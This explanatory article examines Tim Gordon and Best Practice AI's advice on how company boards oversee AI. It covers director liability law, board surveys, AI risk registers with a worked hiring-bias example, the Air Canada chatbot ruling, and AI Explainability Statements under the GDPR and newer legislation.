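# Tim Gordon on what boards and executives owe in overseeing AI

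## Who Tim Gordon is and why he holds the board responsible for AI

Tim Gordon is a consultant who advises companies on how to use and control artificial intelligence (AI). He founded the London firm Best Practice AI with Simon Greenman. He has advised on AI strategy and governance since 2018, according to *Tim Gordon*, a short biography on the business school website INSEAD Knowledge. AI governance means the rules, roles and checks by which an organisation decides how it uses AI and who answers for it. Gordon and Greenman say the board should answer for it. The board is made up of the directors, who are legally responsible for a company and supervise its managers.

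Gordon came to the subject from media and politics. Best Practice AI's *Built on experience. Not theory* traces his career from the Financial Times through the Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, to the Liberal Democrats, the British political party he ran as chief executive from 2012 to 2017. He also advised the Deputy Prime Minister, and he is a trustee of Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation. Greenman, the technologist of the pair, has a degree in computing and AI and helped found MapQuest, an early online map service.

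Gordon has published little of his own on corporate AI. Best Practice AI's *Thought Leadership*, the firm's list of its publications and talks, lists him as the sole author of a 2019 essay on bias in AI case studies and a 2022 article on the AI Explainability Statement, a public document that explains in plain language why, when and how an organisation uses AI and how it is overseen. Best Practice AI's *Articles & Press* adds a 2022 piece on bias and two 2021 letters to the Financial Times, in one of which he complained that people hold AI to a standard they would never apply to human interviewers. Most of his other articles concern elections, search engines and competition with China. He presented his work on boards with Greenman, and it draws on a World Economic Forum project with many contributors.

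The two men also sell what they recommend. They closed their main presentation to directors with a list of the firm's services, including AI governance and risk management. A director who has just been told that the board is ultimately responsible for AI risk has a reason to hire help. The claim may still be right, but it needs support from outside the firm.

### What a board does that management does not

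Management means the executives who run the company day to day and report to the board. The board appoints the chief executive, approves strategy and the largest spending decisions, and checks that financial, legal and safety controls are working. At a bank, managers would choose a credit-scoring model, test it and run it. Directors would ask who approved the model, what risks the managers found, and how the board would learn if the model began turning away good customers.

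Jørgensen (2026), in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, describes boards as part-time bodies that meet periodically and depend heavily on what executives choose to show them. Any account of board responsibility for AI has to take those limits into account.

### The 2021 briefing

Gordon and Greenman set out their account in Best Practice AI's *Boardroom AI Briefing*, a slide presentation for the London technology festival CogX on 14 June 2021. They organised it as seven conversations that a board should have, each with a conclusion for directors.

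1. **What is AI?** Software that finds patterns in large sets of data and uses them to make predictions. Gordon and Greenman told directors to attend to such narrow systems and to treat general intelligence as exciting but less relevant, advice that predates ChatGPT by more than a year.
2. **How are companies using it?** Directors should imagine what they would do with 1,000 interns, and then remember that these interns are brittle. One slide showed a school bus that an image classifier had labelled a garbage truck, a punch bag and a snow plough, each time with at least 92% confidence.
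3. **Why is it hard to deliver?** A trial version might take two months, while getting the data and processes ready for the next stage might take six to eighteen.
4. **What does it do to strategy?** The advantage goes to companies that are able to do AI, which for Gordon and Greenman meant having their data in order.
5. **What does it do to staff?** It will change how companies organise work and whom they employ.
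6. **What are the risks?** Gordon and Greenman grouped them as strategic, operational, and legal and ethical, and urged boards to plan at once for regulation, lawsuits and damage to reputation.
7. **How should the company govern it?** The board, which Gordon and Greenman called "ultimately responsible", must decide how to oversee five kinds of risk from AI: operational, reputational, economic, regulatory and legal.

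The first five conversations are mostly education, and the seventh gives the reason for it. Gordon and Greenman did not argue for the conclusion at length. Earlier in the slides they had condensed more than a hundred sets of ethical principles for AI into six, the last being that people, and ultimately the board, are accountable. They then turned to who does what, presenting a division of labour as examples of the World Economic Forum's recommendations.

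| | The board | Management |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Understands the opportunities and risks | Writes the business plan for AI |
| Risk | Settles which AI activity needs controls, and conducts a risk review | Maps potential risks across possible uses |
| Ethics | Makes sure that an ethics code exists | Drafts the code and policies, and builds privacy and auditability into systems |
| Organisation | Decides who holds each duty, and updates its committees to match | Trains staff, extends controls to outside parties, and considers a separate internal audit team |

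Management also publishes the Explainability Statement. Gordon and Greenman advised companies to appoint a leader for responsible AI to link management with the board. They did not yet advise giving each AI system a business owner, the executive who wants the system, signs off its business case and answers for its results.

A part-time director can do most of the board's tasks, such as asking whether a code exists or deciding which committee receives the reports. Responsibilities in the second row are less clearly divided. The board and management both examine risk, and a board that conducts its own review will in practice rely on management's map of the risks. Internal audit could give directors a second opinion, but it is listed in management's column, and only as something to consider.

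### The World Economic Forum toolkit

The division comes from *Empowering AI Leadership*, a toolkit for directors that the World Economic Forum launched at its annual Davos meeting in January 2020. Best Practice AI was one contributor. Kay Firth-Butterfield, then the Forum's head of AI, later called the firm "a key part of the team" in a testimonial that the firm publishes. The board's task of deciding whether to "keep, reassign or set up new governance responsibilities" is taken almost word for word from a step in the toolkit's governance module.

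In that module, the Forum gave directors a worksheet for allocating responsibilities themselves. The board crosses out any activity the company does not carry out, checks whether someone already oversees each of the rest, decides on its committees, and then assigns every remaining activity to named bodies. The last step separates seven kinds of responsibility: overseeing, approving, deciding, recommending, advising, carrying out and being kept informed. For example, a company defining unacceptable performance by an AI system might have its technology chief recommend a threshold, its chief executive decide on it and the board's risk committee approve it. Gordon and Greenman's two columns could not show these distinctions. They also left out a third body, which the Forum discussed at length: an ethics board independent enough to resist commercial pressure.

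The toolkit also includes an argument, missing from the slides, for why the board is responsible for AI. The Forum started from the G20 and OECD corporate governance principles, under which a board guides strategy, reviews risk policy and oversees senior executives. On that view, the board is responsible for AI because it is responsible for everything the company does. The Forum argued that AI deserves separate attention because it can learn and make complex decisions independently while remaining open to human bias and criminal misuse, and existing committees may have no one watching for these risks. The Forum added that none of this was legal advice.

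### Responsibility in law

"Ultimately responsible" can mean that the board must account for what went wrong, or that directors may have to pay for it. The law supports the first meaning far more than the second.

In Britain, section 174 of the Companies Act 2006 requires every director to exercise reasonable care, skill and diligence. Courts compare a director's conduct with what a reasonably diligent person would have done with the general knowledge, skill and experience expected in that role, plus any more that the director actually has. Ignorance of AI therefore does not lower the standard, and a former software executive is held to a higher one than a retired diplomat. After a single trader's hidden losses destroyed Barings Bank in 1995, the High Court held that directors may delegate tasks and place reasonable trust in those below them, but must keep supervising the work. The same principle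 would probably apply if the trader were an AI model. However, directors owe this duty to the company, so a customer harmed by an AI system cannot sue them under section 174.

Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, imposes a specific duty of oversight on directors, which its courts have developed since the *Caremark* case of 1996. Directors breach it if they utterly fail to set up any system for reporting and control, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. Either way, shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty and were not merely careless. The judge in *Caremark* thought a claim for breach of this duty was possibly the hardest in corporate law to win.

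Some claims get through the first stage. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed one against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board had no committee or regular process for overseeing food safety. EqualAI's *AI Governance Playbook for Boards*, a guide from an American nonprofit, concludes from the case that directors must make a good-faith effort to ensure they learn of mission-critical legal and regulatory risks, and warns that ignoring clear red flags may support liability.

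A closer parallel for AI may be SolarWinds, a software company whose hacked product exposed thousands of its customers. The board had paid little attention to cybersecurity, but a Delaware court dismissed the shareholders' claim in 2022 because the shareholders had not shown that the directors acted in bad faith or that the company broke the law. Delaware judges have also been unwilling to punish directors for misjudging ordinary business risk. Of the five kinds of risk on Gordon and Greenman's list, the legal and regulatory ones therefore have the strongest support in Delaware law as board responsibilities, and the economic ones have the weakest. Directors who waste a fortune on AI will have to explain themselves to shareholders but are unlikely to owe damages.

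### How often boards discuss AI

Boards face so little threat of liability that what they do about AI is largely their own choice. Deloitte, the accounting and consulting firm, surveyed 695 directors and executives in January and February 2025. Of these, 17% said AI was on the agenda at every board meeting, and 31% said it was not on the agenda at all, down from 45% in the previous survey. Protiviti, another consultancy, surveyed 772 directors and executives worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 for *The Board's AI Moment* (2026), and 26% reported that AI was discussed at every meeting. The samples differ, so the 17% and 26% figures do not measure a trend. Protiviti also cautions that some respondents may not have counted committee meetings.

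Protiviti also emphasises that 63% of organisations that saw high returns from AI discussed it at every board meeting, against 13% of those that saw low returns. This is weak evidence that board attention improves returns, because the same people supplied both answers and a company with a lot of successful AI has more to discuss.

More boards discuss AI than have formal arrangements for overseeing it. For its *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025), the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), an American membership body, asked directors of listed companies which oversight activities their boards had undertaken. Of 146 respondents, 62% said their board had set aside time for the full board to discuss AI, but only 36% had adopted an AI governance framework and 27% had written AI into committee charters. An audit of where the company was using AI had been conducted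 by 23%, and 6%, or nine respondents, had set metrics for management's reports. The audit figure matters most for Gordon's scheme, because a board cannot decide which uses of AI need controls until someone has identified them. The sample is small, and the survey is more than a year old, so practice may have changed since.

### Whether directors know enough to supervise AI

The obvious objection is that Gordon and Greenman assign the job to people who cannot do it, and much of the evidence for this comes from directors themselves. *Governance of AI* (Marks, Abrash and Probst, 2025) reports that 66% of respondents to the Deloitte survey thought their boards did not know enough about AI. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), 71% of the roughly 600 directors of American listed companies said their board needed stronger AI skills to oversee the company well. Directors in the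 *BDO 2026 Board Survey* (Jaeger, 2026) named keeping pace with AI and other emerging technologies as the biggest challenge they expected.

Supervising a technology takes less expertise than operating it. Boards oversee drug trials and oil rigs with few chemists or engineers among them, and most of what Gordon and Greenman ask of directors concerns who reports what to whom. But directors still need some expertise. In the Barings case, the court also held that they have a continuing duty to acquire and maintain enough understanding of the business to do their job. If AI becomes central to a business, that duty covers AI, and a director who pleads ignorance is admitting a breach. The five educational conversations look better as a way to meet this duty than as a sales pitch.

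A harder problem than educating directors is that their information comes from the managers they supervise, so a selective report can mislead even a well-read director. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 goes further on this point than the 2021 briefing. Leaders of six technology companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed that an independent board committee should receive reports from internal and external auditors as well as from the teams running the controls, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord is voluntary and applies to developers of the most advanced models, but an insurer or a retailer could adopt the same reporting arrangement. Jørgensen expects AI to reduce directors' dependence on managers by letting them analyse and question more of what they receive, and thinks outsiders may then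 expect more diligence from them.

Boards do not seem to be in a hurry to recruit people with the missing knowledge. When PwC asked directors what they look for in a new colleague, 81% rated fit with the board's culture as very important, and 27% said the same of specialised expertise in fields such as AI or cybersecurity.

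## Finding AI risks and recording them in a risk register

Directors who depend on managers for information can insist that managers write it down. The 2021 briefing passed on recommendations that the board conduct a risk review and that management map the risks across the company's possible uses of AI. Both call for a written record, but Gordon and Greenman did not say what form either should take. Gordon does not appear to have written about risk registers, and no title on Best Practice AI's list of publications concerns them. A register is still the usual tool for carrying out his advice. It is a maintained list of risks, with the likelihood, impact, owner and controls for each. Many companies already keep one for fires, fraud and failing suppliers.

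### How a register works

Finding AI risks starts with an inventory of where the company uses AI, including tools it has bought and features that suppliers have added to software it already had. For each use, someone writes down what could go wrong, in enough detail to act on. An entry might read, "The screening tool learns from past hiring decisions and shortlists too few women, and the company faces discrimination claims." This gives a cause, an event and a consequence, so a manager can look for a control at each point, whereas an entry that just says "bias" is too vague.

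Managers then score each risk's likelihood and impact, commonly from 1 to 5, and multiply the two scores. Some companies do this twice, first as if they had no controls and then with the controls in place. If the gap between the results is large, the company is relying heavily on those controls, and directors should ask whether anyone has tested them. The entry also needs a review date, because suppliers update models and staff find new uses for them.

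Every risk needs an owner, but companies often name too many. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports on a survey of 118 firms, which the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Of the firms using AI, 84% had someone accountable for their overall AI framework, but most firms reported three or more accountable people or bodies. Walker and Fallon Smith, an internal auditor and the founder of an AI company, argued in 2026 that nobody is accountable when several people claim to share the job. They want one senior person to own a system's performance from end to end, with the authority to switch it off.

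The system's business owner is the obvious person to score its risks. But an executive who wants a system has a reason to score its risks low, so somebody outside the team should check the scores. *AI governance, risk management, and director duties*, a guide from the Australian law firm Clayton Utz, recommends making a senior executive responsible for AI risk across the company, with clear ownership of the inventory. That executive could check the scores.

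### Strategic, operational, and legal and ethical risks

Gordon and Greenman gave seventeen examples of risk under their three headings. The strategic ones include new entrants and challenges to what the company sells. Chegg, an American company that sold homework help, lost almost half its market value in a day in May 2023 after its chief executive said that ChatGPT was slowing its customer growth. An inventory of Chegg's own AI systems would not have included this risk, because it came from another company's system. A board that wants strategic risks in the register has to ask for them separately.

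Operational risks include failures of quality control, security and customer service. In *Why AI bias is a good thing* (2022), an essay on the firm's site, Gordon gives the example of a factory camera that may miss broken parts because its training images left out some kinds of damage. A company can control this risk fairly easily by testing the camera on known defects and having inspectors recheck a sample of the parts it approves.

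Legal and ethical risks include bias, breaches of privacy, disputes over intellectual property and liability for faulty products. The three headings help people think of risks but are a poor way to sort them, since a single failure can belong under all three. For example, Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer bad service, which led to a legal claim, which led to bad publicity.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

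On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to the airline's policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for the discount within a week. In the months of emails that followed, an airline representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada did not pay the refund. Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

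To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that relying on the statement was reasonable, and that the reliance caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, the airline argued in effect that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it. The link to the correct policy did not help the airline, because customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another and Air Canada could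 not explain why they should have to check. The airline also relied on the terms of its contract without producing them.

Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. The damages were the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost.

Air Canada's legal loss was tiny, and the damage to its reputation came from fighting the claim. Daily Hive's *Air Canada ordered to pay customer after airline's chatbot misguided him* (2024) appeared the day after the decision, and coverage followed around the world. Nobody knows whether the airline lost customers as a result, but a manager who scored this risk by the likely damages would have given it the lowest impact score. A better entry in the register would have included two cheap controls, which were to compare the chatbot's answers with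 the policy whenever either changed and to let complaints staff refund customers whom the chatbot had misled. A small-claims ruling from one Canadian province does not bind courts elsewhere, but Rivers applied ordinary principles of negligence, and a company in another country would be unwise to expect a court to treat its chatbot as a separate party.

### Bias, and Gordon's comparison with people

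Bias is a systematic difference, without good reason, in how a decision process treats groups of people. Gordon addressed it in two letters to the Financial Times in 2021, which Best Practice AI summarises on its site. In "Artificial intelligence is an unforgiving mirror", an April reply to a column by John Thornhill, he argued that AI bias reflects human bias in data, and that seeing it forces an uncomfortable reckoning. In "Humans and machines should both up their game", a December reply to Sarah O'Connor on AI in hiring, he complained about the double standard for AI and human interviewers, pointing out that the humans can be biased, lazy and unsympathetic.

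His 2022 essay develops the first argument. Amazon withdrew a recruitment algorithm that had learned from the company's past hiring to mark women down. Gordon sees such discoveries as a benefit of AI, because managers cannot blame "a few bad apples" when the evidence is hard numbers. The mirror comparison fits Amazon's case well, but it fits two of his other examples less well: image software that labelled Black people as gorillas, and cancer-detection tools whose results vary with skin colour. Faults like these can arise because developers collected too few images of people with dark skin, regardless of how those people were treated in past decisions. The distinction affects what a company writes under "controls" in its risk register. Collecting more images may fix the second kind of fault, but training Amazon's algorithm on more of its old hiring decisions would only have reinforced the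 bias.

A register entry for a hiring tool might look like this. The company and all the figures are invented.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Use of AI | A bought-in tool that shortlists applicants for graduate jobs |
| What could go wrong | The tool learns from past hiring and favours men without good reason; rejected women bring claims and the press reports them |
| Evidence | The tool shortlisted 100 of 500 men and 60 of 500 women, a ratio of 0.6; the ratio when recruiters did the job was 0.5 |
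| Score before controls | Likelihood 4 × impact 4 = 16 |
| Owner | Head of human resources, as business owner |
| Controls | Recruiters reread a sample of rejected applications with names removed; an analyst outside the department checks the ratio every month |
| Score with controls | Likelihood 3 × impact 4 = 12 |
| Review | In three months, or sooner if the supplier updates the tool |

The ratio compares the two groups' chances of being shortlisted. The tool shortlisted 20% of the men and 12% of the women, so the ratio is 12 divided by 20, or 0.6. Under a guideline that American federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, generally counts as evidence that a selection process disadvantages a group. To reach 0.8, the tool would have had to shortlist 80 women alongside the 100 men. The guideline now matters less to the federal government, because a presidential order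 of April 2025 made cases about unequal outcomes without discriminatory intent a low priority for agencies. Rejected applicants can still bring such cases themselves under the Civil Rights Act, which the order did not repeal.

Other places set no threshold. Under British law, a practice is unlawful if it puts one group at a particular disadvantage and the employer cannot justify it as a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. New York City's audits of hiring tools, which Gordon welcomed in his essay, make employers publish the ratio but set no pass mark. A low ratio does not prove bias under any of these rules. The company has to find out whether there is a good reason for it, such as a necessary qualification that fewer of the women held.

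Gordon's comparison helps the company choose between the tool and its recruiters. On these figures, women would do worse if the company scrapped the tool because 0.6 is below 0.8 and went back to the recruiters. The recruiters' 0.5 had presumably drawn no complaint because nobody had calculated it. But the comparison does not make either acceptable, and a woman whom the tool rejects can challenge the company's current process, whatever it replaced. Gordon would probably agree, since he asks both humans and machines to improve in the title of his second letter.

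Even the claim that the tool is fairer than the recruiters needs care. Suppose the recruiters had also considered 500 men and 500 women and had shortlisted 100 of the men. At their ratio of 0.5, they would have shortlisted 50 women, ten fewer than the tool did. Chance alone could easily produce that difference, but it would produce a gap as wide as the one between the tool's 100 men and 60 women less than once in a thousand tries. The company therefore has strong evidence that the tool treats men and women differently, but weak evidence that it improves on the recruiters. A manager who reported only the improvement to the board would mislead it.

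One reason to be stricter with the tool is that a fault in a popular product can shut the same people out at every employer that buys it, while a prejudiced interviewer affects only the candidates he or she meets. But the supplier can test the tool on thousands of applications and correct it everywhere at once, which nobody can do with interviewers.

### The Institute of Directors' questions

*AI Governance in the Boardroom*, a 2025 paper from Britain's Institute of Directors, asks boards whether their risk register captures AI risks. It also asks whether the company has a real-time inventory of its AI systems, including those inside suppliers' products, whether each system still serves its declared purpose, and whether there is a process for pausing one that causes harm. These questions cover much of what the 2021 briefing left out. Gordon and Greenman told boards to conduct a risk review,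 but not how often to repeat it or what to do about a system that passed its first review and later went wrong.

The Institute also gives the board more power, including a final veto over the introduction or continued use of any AI system. An independent review committee, with members from across the company, reports to the board and can pause or veto projects. Directors would therefore hear about risks from people other than the executives who want the system, although employees on the committee may hesitate to contradict those executives.

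The paper's weakness is its length. It contains more than eighty unranked questions, and a part-time board could spend a year of meetings answering them. The question about the inventory should come first, because most of the others depend on its answer.

### What a register misses

Some AI is missing from the inventory because staff use it without telling anyone. Burges Salmon, a British law firm, calls this "shadow" use common practice. Walker and Fallon Smith blame it partly on dependence on suppliers, because when approved tools fall behind what employees need, employees find their own and put company data into them. A ban may only lead staff to hide what they use. Companies would probably get a better inventory by asking staff what they use and promising not to punish honest answers, or by approving a tool staff want.

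Few companies have enough experience of AI failures to calculate a likelihood, so the likelihood score in a risk register is often a manager's guess. Multiplying it by an impact score that is also a guess gives a number that looks more exact than either. It can also give the same score to risks of very different sizes. A mishap that costs £10,000 and happens about once a year might score 5 for likelihood and 1 for impact. A disaster that would cost £50 million and has a 1% chance of happening in any year might score 1 and 5. Both come to 5, but the average yearly loss is about £10,000 from the first and £500,000 from the second.

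Rare, large losses are the hardest to score, because a company may have no example in its own records. Zillow, an American property website, used algorithms to help price houses that it bought and resold. In November 2021 it closed that business after misjudging where prices were going. It wrote down more than half a billion dollars and announced that it would cut a quarter of its staff. Using AI to forecast such shocks does not solve this problem. The Institute of Directors warns that poorly understood financial models can create false confidence and fail to account for extreme events. A simple safeguard is to send every risk with the highest impact score to the board, however unlikely managers think it is.

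Finally, managers may be scoring systems they do not understand. In the 2024 survey, 46% of firms told the Bank of England that they only partly understood the AI they used, and 34% claimed complete understanding. The Bank attributed the difference largely to models bought from other companies. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports on the next edition, published in October 2026, which drew on 196 firms, 105 of which completed the full survey. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems firms rated most important, up from 35% two years earlier. The regulators caution that changes in the sample and questions limit comparison. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 94% had firm-wide AI policies or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems.

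凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same survey, adds that 24% of firms claimed to understand their third-party systems deeply and that 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances about safety. A risk score based on such assurances is largely the supplier's opinion of its own product. Companies can ask for the right to test a system before they sign the contract, and can record a refusal in the register as a risk.

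## Explaining a company's AI to customers and regulators

A risk register is an internal document that a customer turned down by an algorithm never sees, and a regulator may ask for it only after something has gone wrong. For outsiders, the 2021 briefing told management to publish an AI Explainability Statement. This is Best Practice AI's most distinctive practical proposal, but Gordon shares the credit with the law firm Simmons & Simmons and Jacob Turner, a barrister at Fountain Court Chambers in London, who have worked with Best Practice AI to produce its statements.

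### How a company prepares a statement

Best Practice AI describes the method in *Developing an explainability statement for an AI-enabled medical symptom checker* (2023), a case study published on the British government's website, GOV.UK. The firm expects a client to have already invested in audits, such as one for bias, and asks it to document how it governs AI and manages the risks. The work also involves establishing where the data came from, who labelled it, how the company trained the model and who oversees it now.

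The people who know what is needed to explain a company's AI rarely all work in one department. The company has to involve those who build the AI, supply its data, handle regulation, deal with customers and take ultimate responsibility. Outside consultants and lawyers tell the company about any gaps or possible problems they find, so that it can deal with them later. The company then publishes a list of questions and answers on its website.

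HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025) is an example of the finished document. The American company's software scores job applicants' recorded interviews and their performance in short games. HireVue explains that the interview software scores only the words an applicant speaks, not their face or tone of voice, and that it learned from 99,411 ratings by trained human assessors. Applicants can opt out and have a recruiter score their answers. HireVue also identifies its overseers by job title. The psychologist and data scientist on each project are accountable for bias, and a product manager and an engineer are accountable for scoring errors. Their department heads report to the chief executive, who reports to the board.

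### The ICO's six types of explanation

The firm designed the statement in response to guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The guidance helps companies comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is legally binding, but it is not itself a statutory code. The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, and Britain kept its own version after Brexit.

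The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, one part of the guidance, describes six types of explanation. The examples here are invented and concern a bank that uses AI to decide on loans.

| Type | What a bank might tell an applicant |
|---|---|
| Rationale | "We refused the loan mainly because your debt repayments take up half your income." |
| Responsibility | "Our lending team runs the system. Write to this address and an underwriter will review the decision." |
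| Data | "We used your application form and three years of credit records." |
| Fairness | "We compare approval rates for men and women every quarter, and we treated you like others with similar finances." |
| Safety and performance | "We test the model every month against loans whose outcome we know." |
| Impact | "This refusal does not stop you from applying again in six months." |

The ICO also separates explanations of process, which cover how a company designed and runs its system, from explanations of outcome, which cover what happened in a particular case. A company writes an Explainability Statement before a customer applies, so the statement can explain only the process. The bank could use its statement to describe the quarterly checks and the monthly tests, but not to tell this applicant that her debts were the problem.

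### The firm's five reasons

The firm made its case for statements in *Five reasons why your AI needs an Explainability Statement*, a short post from March 2022. The copy on the firm's site carries Greenman's byline, but Best Practice AI's list of publications credits the Medium version to Gordon. The site gives the same byline and date to *Healthily and Best Practice AI publish world's first AI Explainability Statement*, a press release from September 2021, so Greenman may simply have uploaded both.

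The reasons are these:

1. European law expects it, because under the GDPR a company must be able to explain fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects.
2. Preparing one makes people inside the company talk to each other and find out what has "slipped between the cracks".
3. Customers like to know that the information exists, even if few of them want the details.
4. It may protect the company in court. The post cites Dutch cases involving the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola and Italian ones involving the delivery companies Deliveroo and Glovo.
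5. China, New York and California are moving in the same legal direction, and the EU is preparing more regulation.

A sixth point, offered as a bonus, is that Best Practice AI can make the job easy.

The second reason is the most persuasive, and it holds even if nobody outside the company reads the result. A company could get much of the benefit from the meetings alone, although people probably check their answers more carefully when they know a regulator may read them. The legal reasons are easier to test, because courts and legislators have been active since 2022.

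### Healthily, HireVue and the ICO's review

Healthily, a London company, runs an app in which users enter their symptoms, answer questions and receive a report on possible causes and next steps. It published its AI explainability statement in September 2021. Healthily (2021) quoted an ICO spokesperson, who confirmed that the regulator had given feedback, which the published version reflected, and that no regulator had considered such a statement before. The ICO welcomed the statement as an example of how organisations could apply its guidance. Two ICO policy officers also joined Simmons & Simmons' webinar on the subject, *AI Explainability Statements*.

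The ICO commented only on a document. It did not certify that the symptom checker gave sound medical advice, which is outside a data protection regulator's job, or say that Healthily complied with the GDPR. Best Practice AI goes further than the regulator by listing "demonstrates compliance with relevant regulation" among the benefits in its GOV.UK case study.

HireVue (2022) announced its own statement that March and said that the ICO had reviewed it, but quoted nobody from the ICO. The company has since revised the statement at least twice. HireVue (2024) said that the 2022 and 2024 versions were both public, but mentioned the ICO's review only in connection with the 2022 version. An employer who hears that HireVue's statement is "ICO-reviewed" should therefore ask which version the ICO reviewed.

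The 2025 edition of HireVue's statement is on its website. Healthily's statement was on the company's site, according to the 2023 case study, but a current copy is hard to find, which does not prove that Healthily withdrew it. The product has probably changed since then. In *From Symptom Checkers to Smart Chatbots*, Healthily's technology chief, Ribeiro, describes a checker that combines probability calculations with a language model that looks up medical information before it answers. A statement written in 2021 would need a new chapter to explain this design.

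### What courts require a company to explain

The post's fourth reason described the courts' position as already clear, but in March 2022 Uber still had a ruling in its favour that humans had reviewed the algorithm's decisions about drivers. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that ruling in April 2023. According to Fountain Court Chambers, the judges found the human reviews little more than symbolic, so the decisions counted as solely automated and the drivers had a right to an explanation. The judges also refused to let Uber and Ola withhold information as a trade secret. Turner, who worked on both statements, had advised the drivers' lawyer.

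The drivers' union ADCU reported in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* that Uber had to disclose the factors behind the dismissals and the weight given to each. Uber did not comply. In October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

The case supports the firm's warning that secrecy is risky, but an Explainability Statement would not have satisfied the court, because the drivers wanted to know why Uber had dismissed them in particular. Preparing a statement might still have helped Uber, since someone would have had to ask what the human reviewers actually did.

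A general description of an automated decision can be of little use to the person affected, as an Austrian case shows. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the court called CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. The agency told her it had given "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data. According to the Viennese court handling the dispute, the information she received even suggested that her credit was good.

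The Viennese court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the agency owed her. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the judges held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of how the automated process works and of its result in their own case. The company must describe the procedure it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For example, an agency could say that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show them to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

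The judgment strengthens the firm's first reason, but it also shows that the firm's product, a statement setting out the procedure once for everyone, is not enough. The company also needs a system to explain individual results on request.

It is also unclear who has to do the explaining. If applicants want to challenge a decision, HireVue tells them to go to the employer, because the employer decides whom to hire. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient relies on it heavily. HireVue says it handles applicants' data only on employers' instructions, so a court might treat it differently from SCHUFA. But an employer that relies on HireVue's scores could owe applicants explanations that it cannot give without HireVue's help.

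### New legislation in Britain and the EU

British courts do not have to follow EU judgments made since Brexit, and Parliament has replaced the GDPR's article on automated decisions with a looser one in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The old article let a company make significant decisions by machine alone only in a few exceptional cases. The lawyer Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the new approach as "allow-with-safeguards". Since 5 February 2026 a company has been able to automate most such decisions if it tells people about them, lets them make their case and contest the result, and provides human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records.

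For a British company, the Act weakens the first reason by relaxing the law on automation, but also strengthens it, because as companies automate more decisions they will have more people to inform. The ICO published draft guidance on the new rules in March 2026. It must also write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The regulations requiring the code were due to take effect on 12 May, according to *Automated decision-making* (Vaswani and Leiu, 2026). A company drafting a statement now should expect to revise it when the code appears.

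In the EU, part of the regulation that the post anticipated has been delayed. The AI Act places duties on companies that make or use high-risk systems, including hiring software, and HireVue wrote its 2025 statement partly with the Act in mind. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. A board could reasonably delay some of its preparations for the Act, but the GDPR already applies, so the postponement does not excuse leaving a rejected applicant without an explanation.

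The post was right about California. In 2025 the state adopted rules that also concern the individual's own case, letting consumers ask how a business used automated technology to make a significant decision about them.

### What a statement leaves out

The first weakness, which Best Practice AI concedes in its case study, is that a statement can propose improvements to a company's processes but "cannot make them happen". The consultants give their list of gaps to the company, and the public sees the finished answers. Directors should ask for the list and have management enter each gap in the risk register with an owner and a date. Otherwise a company could publish an impressive account of its oversight without fixing the problems the exercise uncovered.

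When a company explains its AI, it is also describing itself, with help from advisers it pays. HireVue calls built-in bias "more of a perceived than actual risk" in its case. It reports that an unnamed audit firm found that it exceeded the standards in eight areas out of ten and met them in the other two, and calls this "a 90% achievement rate" without explaining how it got that figure. It also says its software scores interviews much as experts would but without their unconscious biases, although the software learned from experts' ratings. HireVue does adjust its models to narrow the gaps between groups, so this last claim may be partly true, but a sceptical reader would want to see the pass rates at real employers.

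Yet HireVue admits in the same document that it needs employers to supply data about applicants' protected characteristics before it can correct any bias in a tool already in use. An employer that has never sent this data therefore knows that HireVue isn't checking the tool for bias among its applicants.

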